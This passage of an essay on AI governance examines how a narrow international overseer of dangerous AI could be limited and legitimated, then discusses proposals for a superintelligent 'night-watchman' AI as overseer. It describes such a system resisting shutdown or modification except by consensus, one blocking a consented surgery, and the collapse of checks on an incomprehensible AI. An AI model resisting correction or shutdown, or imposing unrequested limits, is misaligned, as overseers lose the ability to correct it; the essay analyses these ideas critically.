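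If a list is too hard to amend, officials may stretch its existing entries instead, as Congress did with its power over commerce. A list that is hard to amend therefore needs a court that will enforce its wording.

Expiry dates are meant mainly to stop a mandate from growing in a crisis. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, who held emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, is said to have dealt with the crisis and resigned within 16 days. The limit later failed when generals with armies ignored it. Sulla took the office without a fixed term in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC.

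Modern expiry dates have had mixed results:

| American example | Who had to renew it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency over Iran, 1979 | The president, every year | Every president since has renewed it |
| 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | Congress, by the end of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions |
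| Ban on assault weapons, 1994 | Congress, after ten years | It lapsed in 2004 |
| Texas state agencies, since 1977 | The state legislature, usually every 12 years after a review | The legislature has abolished about 40 outright but renewed most |

Renewal is close to automatic when the person who uses a power can also renew it. When a legislature has to pass a new law, most programmes still survive, but some end, and legislators can demand changes as a condition of renewal. Congress did this in 2015, when it ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under one of the two temporary Patriot Act powers. An overseer should therefore never be able to renew its own mandate.

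Expiry dates can also end programmes that are still needed, as happened with the security rules for American chemical plants in 2023. If an overseer needs renewal every five years and has a 90 per cent chance each time, it has a 34 per cent chance of being shut down by the fourth renewal decision, however useful it has been. It would be safer to put expiry dates on particular powers and new list entries than on the whole institution.

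Even with these devices, other agencies may still want the overseer's files, so founders can also separate the people who inspect from the people who give orders, and limit what passes between them. The United Nations learned the need for this in Iraq, where American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. After newspapers revealed this in January 1999, Iraq had a good argument for keeping inspectors out. The UN replaced the inspection body that December and staffed the new one with its own employees instead of people on loan from governments.

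But barriers can also cause investigators to miss threats. In August 2001, FBI agents were looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help hijack an airliner on 11 September. They refused a criminal investigator's offer to join the search because they believed that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations forbade it. The official commission on the attacks later concluded that they had misunderstood the rules. An overseer's barrier would need an exception for evidence of a listed danger, written plainly enough for a junior inspector to apply without a lawyer.

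### The danger nobody listed

Each of these safeguards makes the list harder to extend, so the list will not cover the next unforeseen danger in time. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long an addition can take. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Novichok agents were not on the treaty's lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors check. Members agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If an unlisted danger has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, a delay of that length carries a 24 per cent risk of one.

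The delay mattered less for chemical weapons because the treaty also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. A minimal overseer could not adopt such a broad ban without giving up its short list.

One possible compromise is a temporary extension. The overseer could add a danger to the list at once, but the entry would lapse after, say, six months unless a majority of its members confirmed it. American drug law has included a similar power since 1984. Officials can place a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, and for a third if they are working on a permanent listing. In February 2018 they did this for a family of substances related to fentanyl. Congress extended the controls repeatedly and made them permanent in July 2025. Temporary entries may therefore tend to stay, but in this case elected legislators had to vote each time to keep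 them.

The Indian state of Bihar shows how officials can get around such a rule. When a state's legislature is not sitting, the governor can issue an ordinance with the force of law. It lapses six weeks after the legislature returns, unless legislators turn it into an ordinary law. Between 1967 and 1981, Bihar's governors issued 256 ordinances and kept reissuing them as they lapsed, some for as long as 14 years. The economist D. C. Wadhwa discovered the practice and challenged it in India's Supreme Court, which condemned it in 1986. An overseer's mandate should therefore forbid reissuing a lapsed entry without significant new evidence.

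What happens if the members do nothing also matters a great deal. Europe's parliaments rarely object to anything within eight weeks, so an entry that stood unless a third of them objected would nearly always stand. Under the opposite rule, an entry lapses unless a majority confirms it. This preserves the members' freedom when they do nothing, but may leave them exposed to a real danger. Suppose all 27 members would support an entry, but each has only an even chance of voting before the deadline. The entry would lapse half the time. If each had a 70 per cent chance, it would survive about 99 per cent of the time. Founders who choose the confirmation rule should therefore oblige every member to hold a vote, even if the result is no.

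The temporary power needs its own limit, or the overseer could use it to add hiring software to the mandate for six months. The founders could restrict it to new ways of causing harms the mandate already covers, such as mass death across borders. The overseer could then add an unforeseen weapon within days, but adding an unforeseen kind of harm, such as a gradual loss of human influence, would still require a full amendment.

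## By what right does the overseer act?

A closed list and a strict court can limit what an overseer does, but people still need a reason to obey the orders it gives. Suppose 30 governments have founded an overseer and staffed it with scientists, inspectors and lawyers. It orders a company in Brazil to withhold a new model because a test shows that the model gives serious help with a weapon. The company's engineers think the test is wrong. They may comply because they fear a fine, but their fear doesn't give the overseer a right to command them, just as a hostage's fear doesn't give a kidnapper that right.

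Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing disobedience. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An overseer needs sociological legitimacy because engineers who distrust it will not report their discoveries. But a good press office can persuade people that an overseer has the right to rule when it doesn't, so the founders also need an argument that it does.

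### Consent, votes and results

Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them, so the simplest argument for the overseer's authority is that Brazil's government signed. But neither the company nor Brazil's citizens signed anything. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory, comparing them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A government's signature can also be weak evidence of agreement if refusing would have cut off the country's access to advanced chips. And the states with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse, so an overseer that relied on consent alone would have no authority where it most needed it.

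Elections work better inside a federation. Voters choose legislators, who write the list and appoint the overseer's head, much as they do for a central bank. This gives more authority to the mandate than to any particular order. Officials would issue an order within days, on evidence that voters could not see, and the next election might be three years away and mostly about other issues, such as taxes. There is no electorate above the national level, and some of the governments on the overseer's council would be unelected.

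The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes "input legitimacy", which comes from government by the people, from "output legitimacy", which comes from solving their common problems effectively. An overseer seems well suited to output legitimacy because almost everyone wants to avoid mass death, but good results can't settle how much people should give up for safety, and people disagree about that. A country with many untreated patients, for example, may accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical research. The decision rule for blocking a model uses figures for the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss, and both figures depend on such preferences.

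The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a different argument. His *The Problem of Authority* describes the problem as how to justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* sets out two of the conditions. The "normal justification thesis" requires that a person conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by intending to follow the authority than by not doing so. The "independence condition" requires that the matter be one where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but would fail the second condition. The overseer meets it easily, because nobody has a valuable interest in deciding independently whether to help poison a city.

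The normal justification thesis is harder to satisfy. Raz thinks authority varies from person to person, and suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. The Brazilian engineers could claim the same exemption, since they know their own model best. Suppose they are right, and that ten companies have found the same dangerous method. Each company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, while the overseer has a 20 per cent chance. If the companies decide separately and their errors are independent, they face the unilateralist's curse, with a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one releases it. If they all defer to the overseer, the chance is at most 20 per cent. All ten therefore have reason to obey the overseer, even though it knows less than any of them.

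This is a good argument for having some common authority, but it doesn't show who should hold it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis does not capture when democratic authority is legitimate. For example, if a group of gifted scientists seized the overseer's offices and did its work slightly better than the appointed staff had, they might pass Raz's test, but most people would still want them arrested.

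### "What makes you boss?"

As Rost explains, the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer a right to govern from superior knowledge. A doctor may know that a patient will die without a blood transfusion, but if the patient is competent and refuses, the doctor may not force it on him. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund adds that experts as a group may share biases that other people can reasonably fear even without being able to identify them. This would be an obvious problem for an overseer, because most people qualified to judge a model's weapon skills have worked for AI companies or weapons laboratories and may share those employers' sense of what counts as a normal risk.

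In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl warned that Americans had let decisions about nuclear strategy pass from democratic control to a small group of "guardians". He argued that physicists and generals knew how the weapons worked but had no special insight into how many deaths a country should risk, or for what. The same is true of a virologist deciding whether a one-in-500 chance of catastrophe justifies blocking a vaccine model.

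The company's case differs from the patient's, because the patient risks only his own life. Estlund's own argument from "normative consent" suits emergencies. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help her with the injured after a plane crash. The passenger never agreed to take orders from her, but Estlund holds that she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse his consent, and so refusing does not free him from the duty to obey.

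Of these grounds, normative consent is the closest to what a minimal overseer does. It also explains why the company could not escape the overseer's authority merely by refusing it. But everyone in Estlund's example can see the wreck, and the attendant's authority ends when the injured are safe. The overseer responds to an emergency that has only been predicted in a test report, and refusing to act on a prediction is wrong only if there is good reason to believe it.

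Buchanan and Keohane propose that a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and meet three further conditions. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct must broadly match its stated aims and procedures. Because people disagree about what justice requires, the institution must also give outsiders enough reliable information to check its work, and must be willing to revise its terms. Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states is not enough by itself, since many governments do not represent their people, but they also think it unrealistic to demand a world democracy.

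This standard is reasonable but demanding for an overseer. If inspectors held back Brazilian models while overlooking similar ones in a founder's laboratory, the overseer would fail on integrity however good its results were. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of the standard, places it in a literature whose writers see a widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for it. The condition about benefits is the hardest for an overseer, because the benefit is a catastrophe that does not happen.

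### Nobody can see the catastrophe that did not happen

In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more repairing software that might have failed when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Very little went wrong. Engineers took this as proof that the repairs had worked, while critics took it as proof that most of them had been unnecessary. The critics could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few failures, though defenders could reply that those countries used software others had repaired. A worldwide overseer would act in every country, so no comparison of this kind would be possible.

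Twenty quiet years weaken two of the grounds for the overseer's authority, because they leave very little to assess. Output legitimacy depends on results, and Rost points out that, on Raz's account, people subject to an authority need not understand its reasoning as long as they can assess its track record.

The overseer could make part of its record visible by retesting the blocked models later, in a secure laboratory and with better methods. Suppose it has blocked 20 models, and independent scientists confirm that 8 of them had the listed capability. The public would then know that the other 12 blocks were false alarms, which is more than it knows about most regulators. But the scientists could not show that anyone would have used the 8. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that none of them would have done so is 66 per cent (0.95⁸).

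The overseer should therefore ask people to judge it on its accuracy about capabilities, not on the number of lives it claims to have saved. It could also publish its predictions after a delay. For example, a 2027 prediction that rivals would have a certain dangerous capability by 2029 would have proved right or wrong by 2030.

### Evidence that the accused may not see

As with the hydrogen bomb article, an overseer that published its reasons for stopping the Brazilian model might reveal the method. METR's reviewers already rely on material withheld from the public, but secrecy is more serious when an authority uses withheld evidence to stop someone, because she can't properly answer evidence she isn't allowed to see.

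Courts have tried several compromises. Under a 1980 American law, prosecutors in a criminal case may offer the defence a summary of classified evidence. If the judge finds the summary unfair and the government still refuses to disclose more, the judge can dismiss the charge. This protects defendants well, but an overseer could not safely copy it. Dropping an order to protect the overseer's secrets would allow the company to release the model, which could be far more dangerous than letting one suspect go free.

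Britain uses "special advocates" in some national security cases, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person concerned, but normally may not discuss the case with him once they have seen it. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that terrorism suspects living under heavy restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions, even if the details stay secret. A suspect who knows only that he is accused of being "a danger" cannot produce an alibi, as he could if he knew he was accused of attending a meeting in Leeds on a certain day.

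In 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008, even though the EU had been carrying out a Security Council decision. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, and took Kadi off it in 2012. National courts might likewise refuse to enforce an overseer's orders if its founders left out any right of reply.

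The Brazilian company is in a better position than Kadi was, because the evidence concerns its own model. The overseer can show the company's engineers the test results without teaching them much they couldn't discover themselves. Secrecy does more damage when the danger depends on somebody else's discovery. Suppose a mathematician is about to publish a theorem that looks harmless, but the overseer knows from a company's confidential report that the theorem completes a method of breaking common encryption. The overseer cannot explain an order not to publish without revealing the method. A special advocate, advised by another mathematician, could check the claim, and the overseer could publish its reasons once everyone had changed their encryption. Until then, the mathematician would have to accept an order she could not contest herself.

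### Who gains from the trigger?

An authority also loses its claim to obedience if the people who wrote its rules did so for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made this charge on the day Amodei published his November essay. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, which he put at about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models.

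The economics behind the accusation is sound. If audits and tests cost every covered company $50 million a year, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay about 8 per cent of its revenue. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so Anthropic would pay less than 0.1 per cent.

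But the rules proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind its draft bill, would apply only to developers that meet the computation test and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small business with a custom model would meet neither financial condition. Sacks's point is stronger for companies just above the thresholds, and for small firms that build on a larger developer's open model, since that developer might stop publishing its models.

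Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in an August post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and that its preferred form of pacing would not constrain those catching up. He also compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Sacks replied, Kahn reports, that an AI agency would create long queues for approval and that AI was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei also wrote that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue limit, which is an overstatement because the law still requires smaller frontier developers to report serious incidents. The legal site Lawfare notes that start-ups contest his account of how such laws affect smaller firms.

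Other critics suspect self-interest without sharing Sacks's dislike of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants rules for the industry but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for a slower pace may be sincere but thinks it would also give the leading laboratories a strategic benefit. Hashim's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thought Anthropic's October draft was so weak that it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and he attributed the draft to the company's business interests.

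Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That is plausible, and regulatory capture often happens this way, because legislators short of expertise get it from the companies they mean to regulate.

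Nobody outside Anthropic can settle what its motives are, but anyone can examine whom the plan's terms favour. An industry that had captured its regulator would probably want protection from lawsuits in return for obeying the rules. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei rejects this in his November essay, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had complied with every regulation. On that point the plan runs against Anthropic's interests. The numerical thresholds are more open to suspicion, because a small change in one can decide which of Anthropic's rivals it covers. Founders could take evidence from companies about the thresholds and have people with no stake in the industry set them.

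### The states that were not in the room

Founding states can favour themselves too. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, counts a member as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five states did: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to verify this. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons, and each can veto any amendment to the treaty.

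India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its politicians have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Yet more than 180 states without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal terms. Many had good reason to, since a country gains a great deal if its neighbours also forgo nuclear weapons. Unequal terms can therefore win real consent if the weaker side gets something in return and the stronger side keeps its promises.

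An overseer for AI could not leave alone countries that had not joined as easily as the treaty left India, because a dangerous laboratory might move to one of them, so it would want to bind them too. The Security Council did something similar in 2004, when its 15 members ordered all 191 members of the United Nations to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. The aim was narrow and popular, but several governments objected that a small council had begun to legislate for the world.

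People outside the United States have already experienced this with AI. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, users in other countries had no vote on the decision and no obvious way to appeal. Kahn reports that the British government has since been assessing how losing access to leading models would harm the country. If the states that host today's top developers founded an overseer, they might be tempted to copy the treaty's cut-off date, letting existing developers keep their models and forbidding anyone else to build similar ones. A company in Brazil would have little reason to respect that rule, because its duty not to endanger others is no greater than that of a company in California.

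### Does a narrow power need less justification?

Defenders of a minimal overseer could reply that it doesn't need this much justification. A man who sees his neighbour about to drop a match in a petrol store may grab her arm without any theory of legitimate government, and without claiming a general right to rule her. If the overseer only ever intervenes in this way, perhaps it needs no more authority than he does.

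That works when the danger is obvious and close. But the decision rule can justify blocking a model that has a one in 500 chance of being catastrophic. At that probability, the overseer would stop about 499 harmless models for each catastrophic one. This is closer to quarantine, in which officials confine people who may not be infected. Governments can defend quarantine, but they need a public law, a way to appeal and, ideally, compensation for the people who lose out. An overseer that compensated companies for false alarms would have a much stronger claim to the right to stop them.

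Enforcing even a short list may require very wide surveillance. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes the same point about a cheap, easily built "doomsday device". Narrowness also has a disadvantage, because someone who loses under a broad government's trade policy may gain from its schools or roads, while a body with one subject can offer the same few companies only further restrictions. A narrow mandate therefore leaves founders fewer powers to justify, but each one needs as much justification as it would if a general government held it.

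Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the Roman republican tradition, would go further. He defines freedom as non-domination. Someone dominates you if he can interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not he ever does. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has to keep him in a good mood. By this standard, an overseer that issued one order in 30 years could still dominate every laboratory in the world. A company might decide not to criticise the overseer's officials even if they had done nothing.

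Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, objects that this gives too much weight to the mere capacity to interfere. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily enslave the villagers near his cave but has no wish to, and argues that they are hardly less free because he lives there. For Kramer, freedom depends on how probable the interference is. His objection is stronger for a giant than for an institution, because an institution's staff change. If an overseer has ten successive directors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of abusing the office, the chance that at least one will is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even someone who cares only about probabilities should therefore want a check on a power that officials seldom use.

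Pettit accepts coercive power when the people subject to it share equal control over those who hold it, through elections and effective ways to contest decisions. His view also counts in the overseer's favour, because a company that can release a weapon-capable model has power over millions of strangers who cannot contest it. Removing the overseer would leave them under the company's domination.

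If the Brazilian company's government has a vote on the list and the company can challenge the order in an independent court, the overseer's power over it is limited in roughly the way Pettit requires, although secret evidence would weaken the second protection. A patient in a country outside the treaty, who needs a drug that the blocked model would have helped to find, has neither protection. The founders could at least let people like her bring a case, and give states that join later the same vote as those that signed first.

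## Could the overseer itself be an AI system?

Much of the distrust of an overseer is about the people who run it. Directors may abuse their office, inspectors may remember trade secrets, and a council of governments may take weeks to agree. Some writers therefore propose giving the job to an AI system. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), describes one such plan in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). His night watchman is a superhuman AI system whose only task is to keep the peace.

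### A treaty with a machine at its centre

Neyman imagines the United States and China racing towards superintelligence, perhaps a year or two before it arrives. If many people get powerful AI, small groups could commit bioterrorism. If one country gets far ahead, its rivals might start a nuclear war before it becomes unbeatable. Neyman assumes that developers have by then basically learned to align AI systems.

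The major powers would agree on a document listing the watchman's duties. They would then follow the watchman's training closely enough to confirm that nobody had given it secret loyalties. Once running, it would be stronger than any country. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that it could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

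A panel of people or AI systems could settle unclear cases, or the watchman could simulate a panel and follow its decision. The major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. Neyman would not name the United States or China in the amendment rule, because neither may matter much in a hundred years. He sees the watchman as transitional, after which countries might or might not freely form a world government.

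### Nozick's minimal state

The name comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended a "night-watchman state" that protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. The Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* (2023) explains that Nozick took individual rights so seriously that he thought even this state had to be justified against anarchists' objections.

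Nozick's defence begins with people who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate each area, partly because clients of the same agency can settle their disputes more easily. It then stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights in ways that endanger its clients. It is then an "ultraminimal state", which has a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay. He argues that it must compensate the people this ban disadvantages, most naturally by protecting them too. Once it protects everyone, it is a minimal state.

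The duty to compensate would matter for an AI overseer. A laboratory might want to build a superintelligence for medical research and might do no harm with it. By Nozick's reasoning, the overseer could forbid the project but would owe the laboratory compensation. Neyman partly answers this problem, because his watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow other people to have stronger AI.

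Nozick's state also lacks political checks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out, it resembles a business with no elections, no legislature and no competitors to restrain it. A country that disliked the night watchman could not hire another one. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's justification fails at every step. Neyman doesn't need it to succeed, because his watchman would get its authority from a treaty. That still leaves the familiar problem of countries that never signed.

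### Earlier versions

After writing his proposal, Neyman learned that the AI safety researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects Dalrymple's remarks on it. His watchman would give each citizen a score of zero if nobody violated their boundaries, such as their body, and they had basic natural resources. Any violation or shortage would make the score negative. The watchman would try to raise the lowest score, so if three people scored 0, −1 and −5, only helping the third would count as an improvement.

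This rule stops the system from sacrificing one person for the comfort of the rest. But the lowest score on Earth would usually belong to a murder victim or someone starving, so the watchman would have to deal with hunger and with ordinary crime, which Neyman leaves to nations. The rule could also make the system overprotective. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of a system that blocks a surgeon's knife even though the patient has agreed to the operation.

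In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a system only somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would hold back more powerful AI while people worked out how to build it well, and hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel found the idea odious but thought the same of government. The nanny would also have helped to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so its role would not have been minimal. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

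Unlike Neyman's watchman, the nanny has an expiry date, but its 200-year limit is rigid. If researchers found a safe successor after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. Goertzel also answered only "Oops" when he imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the nanny had started work.

The reference page *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building any friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had answered a similar complaint by arguing that the hardest problem is keeping a system's goals stable while it redesigns itself, and that his nanny would barely change itself. Neyman can't give that answer, because his watchman has to keep improving to stay ahead of other AI systems.

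### Do the watchman's duties stay minimal?

A minimal overseer should have two of the watchman's duties: stopping bioterrorists and preventing anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might overpower it. The second duty is broad, because the watchman could allow other advanced systems after auditing them and might oversee their training closely. That would make it a licensing body for much of the AI industry. Neyman also suggests that it could earn the resources it needs by trading in the world economy, in which case it might be licensing its own competitors.

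Stopping invasions is a different task from overseeing capability discoveries. An invasion can be carried out with ordinary tanks, and a body that prevents every invasion has to decide where borders lie. Neyman accepts that China might join only if the treaty made an exception for Taiwan. One commenter on the proposal asked what the watchman would do in two cases that a ban on invasions doesn't settle: if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a persecuted ethnic group tried to secede.

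The watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through the agreed procedure. Without some such protection, an attacker would disable it first. But the same protection would keep out people trying to repair it. Suppose five powers must all agree that it has a fault, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising a real one. They would approve a needed repair only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

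The watchman would also prevent early claims to space. Neyman asks readers to imagine that England had traded its claims in Canada for the rest of the galaxy in 1700. Nobody then could have spoken for later generations or known what the galaxy was worth. A reader replied that everyone would now ignore such a treaty, much as other countries ignored the one in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly explored lands. That reply is convincing for claims on paper, but weaker if a country has launched self-copying probes, which may be impossible to recall. The watchman could stop such a launch without ruling on who owns the galaxy.

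The remaining duties are the hardest to keep narrow. Neyman wants the watchman to prevent other permanent mistakes, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. To do that, the watchman would have to judge how governments treat their opponents. He also wants it to stop unfair bargaining, such as the United States threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A reader objected that most negotiators use tactics that are underhanded in some sense, because they use whatever leverage they have. A watchman with this duty could therefore review almost any trade dispute.

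Neyman could drop the duties on bargaining and dictatorship without weakening the protection against bioterrorism or rogue AI. Keeping them would make governments less likely to sign the treaty, since few would give up both war and hard bargaining.

### Several watchmen, and how to leave one

Neyman suggests several variations. Separate AI systems could handle biology, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Or one system could choose an action, another could check it was within the mandate, and a third could carry it out. If the powers would not trust a single system, a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Neyman admits this doesn't settle what happens when the two watchmen disagree, for example over Taiwan. A weaker watchman could also rely on diplomacy alone.

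Dividing the work helps only to the extent that the systems fail independently. Suppose each of three systems has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three go wrong is one in a million. But if half of each system's risk comes from a flaw in a training method they all share, the chance is about one in 200. Systems trained by rival countries might therefore work better together than three copies trained by one company, as long as the countries used different methods.

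Other readers worried about the terms for leaving the arrangement. Countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. If the watchman forbids war, every deal will be shaped by what happens instead when negotiations fail. Suppose two powers are dividing resources in space worth 100 units and will split the gains from agreeing equally. If failure would leave one with 50 and the other with 10, they gain 40 by agreeing and end up with 70 and 30. If failure would leave each with 20, they end up with 50 each. The founders might have to choose between such defaults at the start, although Neyman hopes to leave these questions to a wiser generation.

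Another reader doubted that an impartial machine would solve much, because powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial people. For example, the United States rejected a 1986 judgment by the International Court of Justice that it had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. Unlike those judges, the watchman could enforce its decisions. But a state that expects to lose would know this before signing, so its reluctance to defer could prevent the treaty.

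### Rost's test

Rost takes a more formal approach and asks whether any superintelligent authority could satisfy ordinary standards for government. He defines the case by five conditions:

- the AI system is far more capable than any person or human institution, and has a defined role among several levels of government;
- a constitution limits it to a particular field, such as monitoring threats to humanity's survival;
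- lower levels keep full authority over everything else;
- people can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it;
- its authority ends unless people regularly renew it.

Neyman's watchman meets the first condition and roughly meets the next two. It has trouble meeting the fourth, because changing the watchman requires a consensus, and it fails the last. Rost also assumes the system tries to do its job, so his objections would remain even if alignment worked.

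Rost next applies six standards, first to human institutions and then to the AI system. He considers failing any one of them enough to reject a proposal, although he concedes that no real institution meets all six perfectly.

| Dimension | Human example | A superintelligent overseer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A court let judges consult a secret sentencing score, with warnings | People could not follow its reasons even if they saw them all | Needs new theory |
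| Accountability | Legislators question central bankers and can change who runs the bank | Legislators could not judge its answers | Contingent |
| Corrigibility (whether people can correct it or shut it down) | Roman dictators usually gave up power on time | It could resist unless it chose not to | Contingent |
| Non-domination | Governments and courts can contest the European Commission's decisions | Nobody could contest its decisions effectively | Needs new theory |
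| Subsidiarity | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | It would outperform lower levels at almost everything, so its mandate would tend to grow | Fixable by design |
| Resilience | Governments added layers of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | One fault could affect everyone | Fixable by design |

"Contingent" failures depend on the limits of current technology. For example, better tools for reading an AI system's reasoning might make the system accountable. Founders could perhaps fix a second kind by using several systems that check one another, or an independent court that rules on the mandate. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are the most serious. Rost thinks that before anyone could fix them, political philosophers would have to explain what it means to justify a decision to people who can't understand it, or to contest an authority far more capable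 than they are.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Defendants could not examine its method because the maker kept it secret, but a statistician with access could have explained it. Rost calls this opacity. A superintelligence could pose a new problem by being incomprehensible, meaning that no human could follow its reasoning even with full access.

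### Checks that fail together

Rost's central claim is that theories of government assume rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that the main requirements of good government fail when they don't. He also finds that several checks would then fail together, whereas in human institutions one can work when another fails. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its head, and the government can appoint someone else when that person's term ends. These checks work because legislators have economists on their staff and can see whether prices are rising. If nobody can evaluate the overseer, its explanations mean little, questioning it achieves nothing, and nobody knows when to replace it.

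Suppose three checks each catch 80 per cent of an overseer's serious mistakes. If the checks work independently, all three miss a mistake only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But suppose all three rely on the same experts, who understand 80 per cent of the overseer's decisions. When the experts don't understand a decision, every check fails, so 20 per cent of mistakes get through, 25 times as many. If the experts understand only 10 per cent of decisions, 90 per cent of mistakes get through, and a fourth check that relies on the same experts would not reduce that share.

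Critics could say that Rost guaranteed this result. His standards come from democratic theory, which requires people to understand and contest power, and he applies them to something he defines as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for human institutions. Central banks largely satisfy it on accountability, for example, while the sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. For each failure, he also asks whether it is due to a problem with the AI system or a limitation of the theory.

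His first reply shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. Rost defines the capability gap as "radical" once people can no longer evaluate the overseer well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is unsurprising that the checks fail together. The second reply is better because it makes the result conditional. If legitimate power must be power that people can understand and contest, they should not grant it to a system they can neither understand nor contest. That is useful, but it leaves open whether a system able to stop bioterrorism would be so incomprehensible.

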